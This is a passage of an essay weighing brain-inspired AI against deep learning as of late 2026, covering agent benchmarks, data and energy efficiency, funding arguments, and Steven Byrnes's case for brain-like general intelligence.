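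The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still contribute ideas to AI in the long term. The short-term part already holds for work on grid cells, where trained networks and transformers have contributed more to theories of the brain than grid cells have to AI.

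### Which gaps remain in late 2026

Brain-inspired proposals are meant to supply what deep learning lacks, so they become less appealing when deep learning gains it by other means. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The progress came from language-model agents, without drawing on theories of grid cells or cortical columns.

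The same month, the research group Epoch AI found clearer limits when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses don't obviously match any of the proposed brain-inspired mechanisms. Poor judgment about which results matter could as easily come from a model's training as from its architecture.

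Both tests involve work on a computer, so they provide little evidence about some of the original complaints. The most important of these is still the lack of continual learning. An agent that relies on saved notes, like an employee who has to reread a file every morning, might do good work without developing new skills.

Language models need far more text for their initial training than a child hears, although a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window, much as a person can. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition created to address this unsolved problem by training language models on about as many words as a child hears up to age 13. The winning models in 2023 and 2024 were modified transformers trained by backpropagation, so progress on data efficiency has also come from improving the conventional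 approach.

The brain no longer uses less energy than deep learning systems to produce a word, but it still uses less to learn. Physical skill is harder to judge. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to behave in its surroundings as capably as a real one. Robots have since become much better at walking, and drones at racing, but these are narrow skills, whereas a squirrel uses the same small brain to climb an unfamiliar tree, escape a cat and find its food again.

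### What defenders can still say

Supporters of brain-inspired AI often reply that deep learning has had far more money and people. Zador, Richards and colleagues asked for investment in basic NeuroAI research for this reason. The gap is so large that comparing Monty with a leading AI company's models is nearly meaningless. But low funding can result from disappointing experiments as well as cause them. Some brain projects have also had plenty of money, such as the European Union's Human Brain Project, which cost about 600 million euros over ten years. It produced no learning method that engineers adopted widely, although most of the money went to neuroscience and computing infrastructure, so the project wasn't a direct test of brain-like AI.

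Neural networks were unfashionable for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and judging them by their popularity in 2005 would have been a serious mistake. That history is an argument for giving the alternatives more time, but neural networks already had practical uses by then. In the late 1990s, convolutional networks were reading a substantial share of American bank cheques. Few of the alternatives have a comparable use, even after thirty years.

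The complaint about benchmarks is more convincing, because standard tests usually give a network a fixed, shuffled collection of examples and measure its accuracy without limiting data or energy. This suits backpropagation and hides the advantages that brains are supposed to have. But proponents' own tests often leave out the strongest competitors. Monty's team, for example, compared it with transformers that had no replay. A useful benchmark would require systems to learn from a long stream of experience, with fixed limits on data, memory and energy, and would let both sides tune their systems.

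Defenders also answer the comparison with birds and airplanes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* argues that the Wright brothers studied birds closely, and that aircraft designers don't aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers aim for human-level intelligence. This is a good reason to study the brain but a weaker reason to copy its parts, since the Wrights learned about balance from how birds twist their wings and then used a propeller.

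Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes the most ambitious case that brain-like algorithms could still lead to general intelligence. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain's volume, learns nearly everything from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends signals that reward or correct the first. On this view, an engineer would need to find the general learning algorithm, which Byrnes thinks is fairly simple, but wouldn't have to reproduce everything an adult brain has learned.

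Byrnes's main evidence is that people used this algorithm to invent science and industry. Human brains evolved long before either, and people had no new genes for physics and no teacher who already knew the answers. Language models, by contrast, start from a huge record of what people have worked out. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will not reach this kind of open-ended competence, and that a different, more brain-like method probably will. Byrnes expects that method to need surprisingly little computation and to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes extremely powerful. Byrnes warns that this would leave little time to make such a system safe.

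If Byrnes is right about the timing, the poor record so far is weak evidence against brain-like AI. An algorithm might do nothing useful until all its essential parts are in place, and testing the parts separately would then miss its value. This also makes the claim hard to check, since a programme that will never work would look equally unimpressive today. The brain is proof that a general learning algorithm exists, but not that neuroscience is the quickest way to find one.

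Recent progress also challenges Byrnes's view of language models, which have now solved open problems in mathematics that no human could have shown them how to solve. Byrnes's position is strongest on learning continually from experience, which those models still do poorly. A brain-like system that learned this way better than a well-equipped language model, even on a modest scale, would be much stronger evidence than another resemblance to the cortex.
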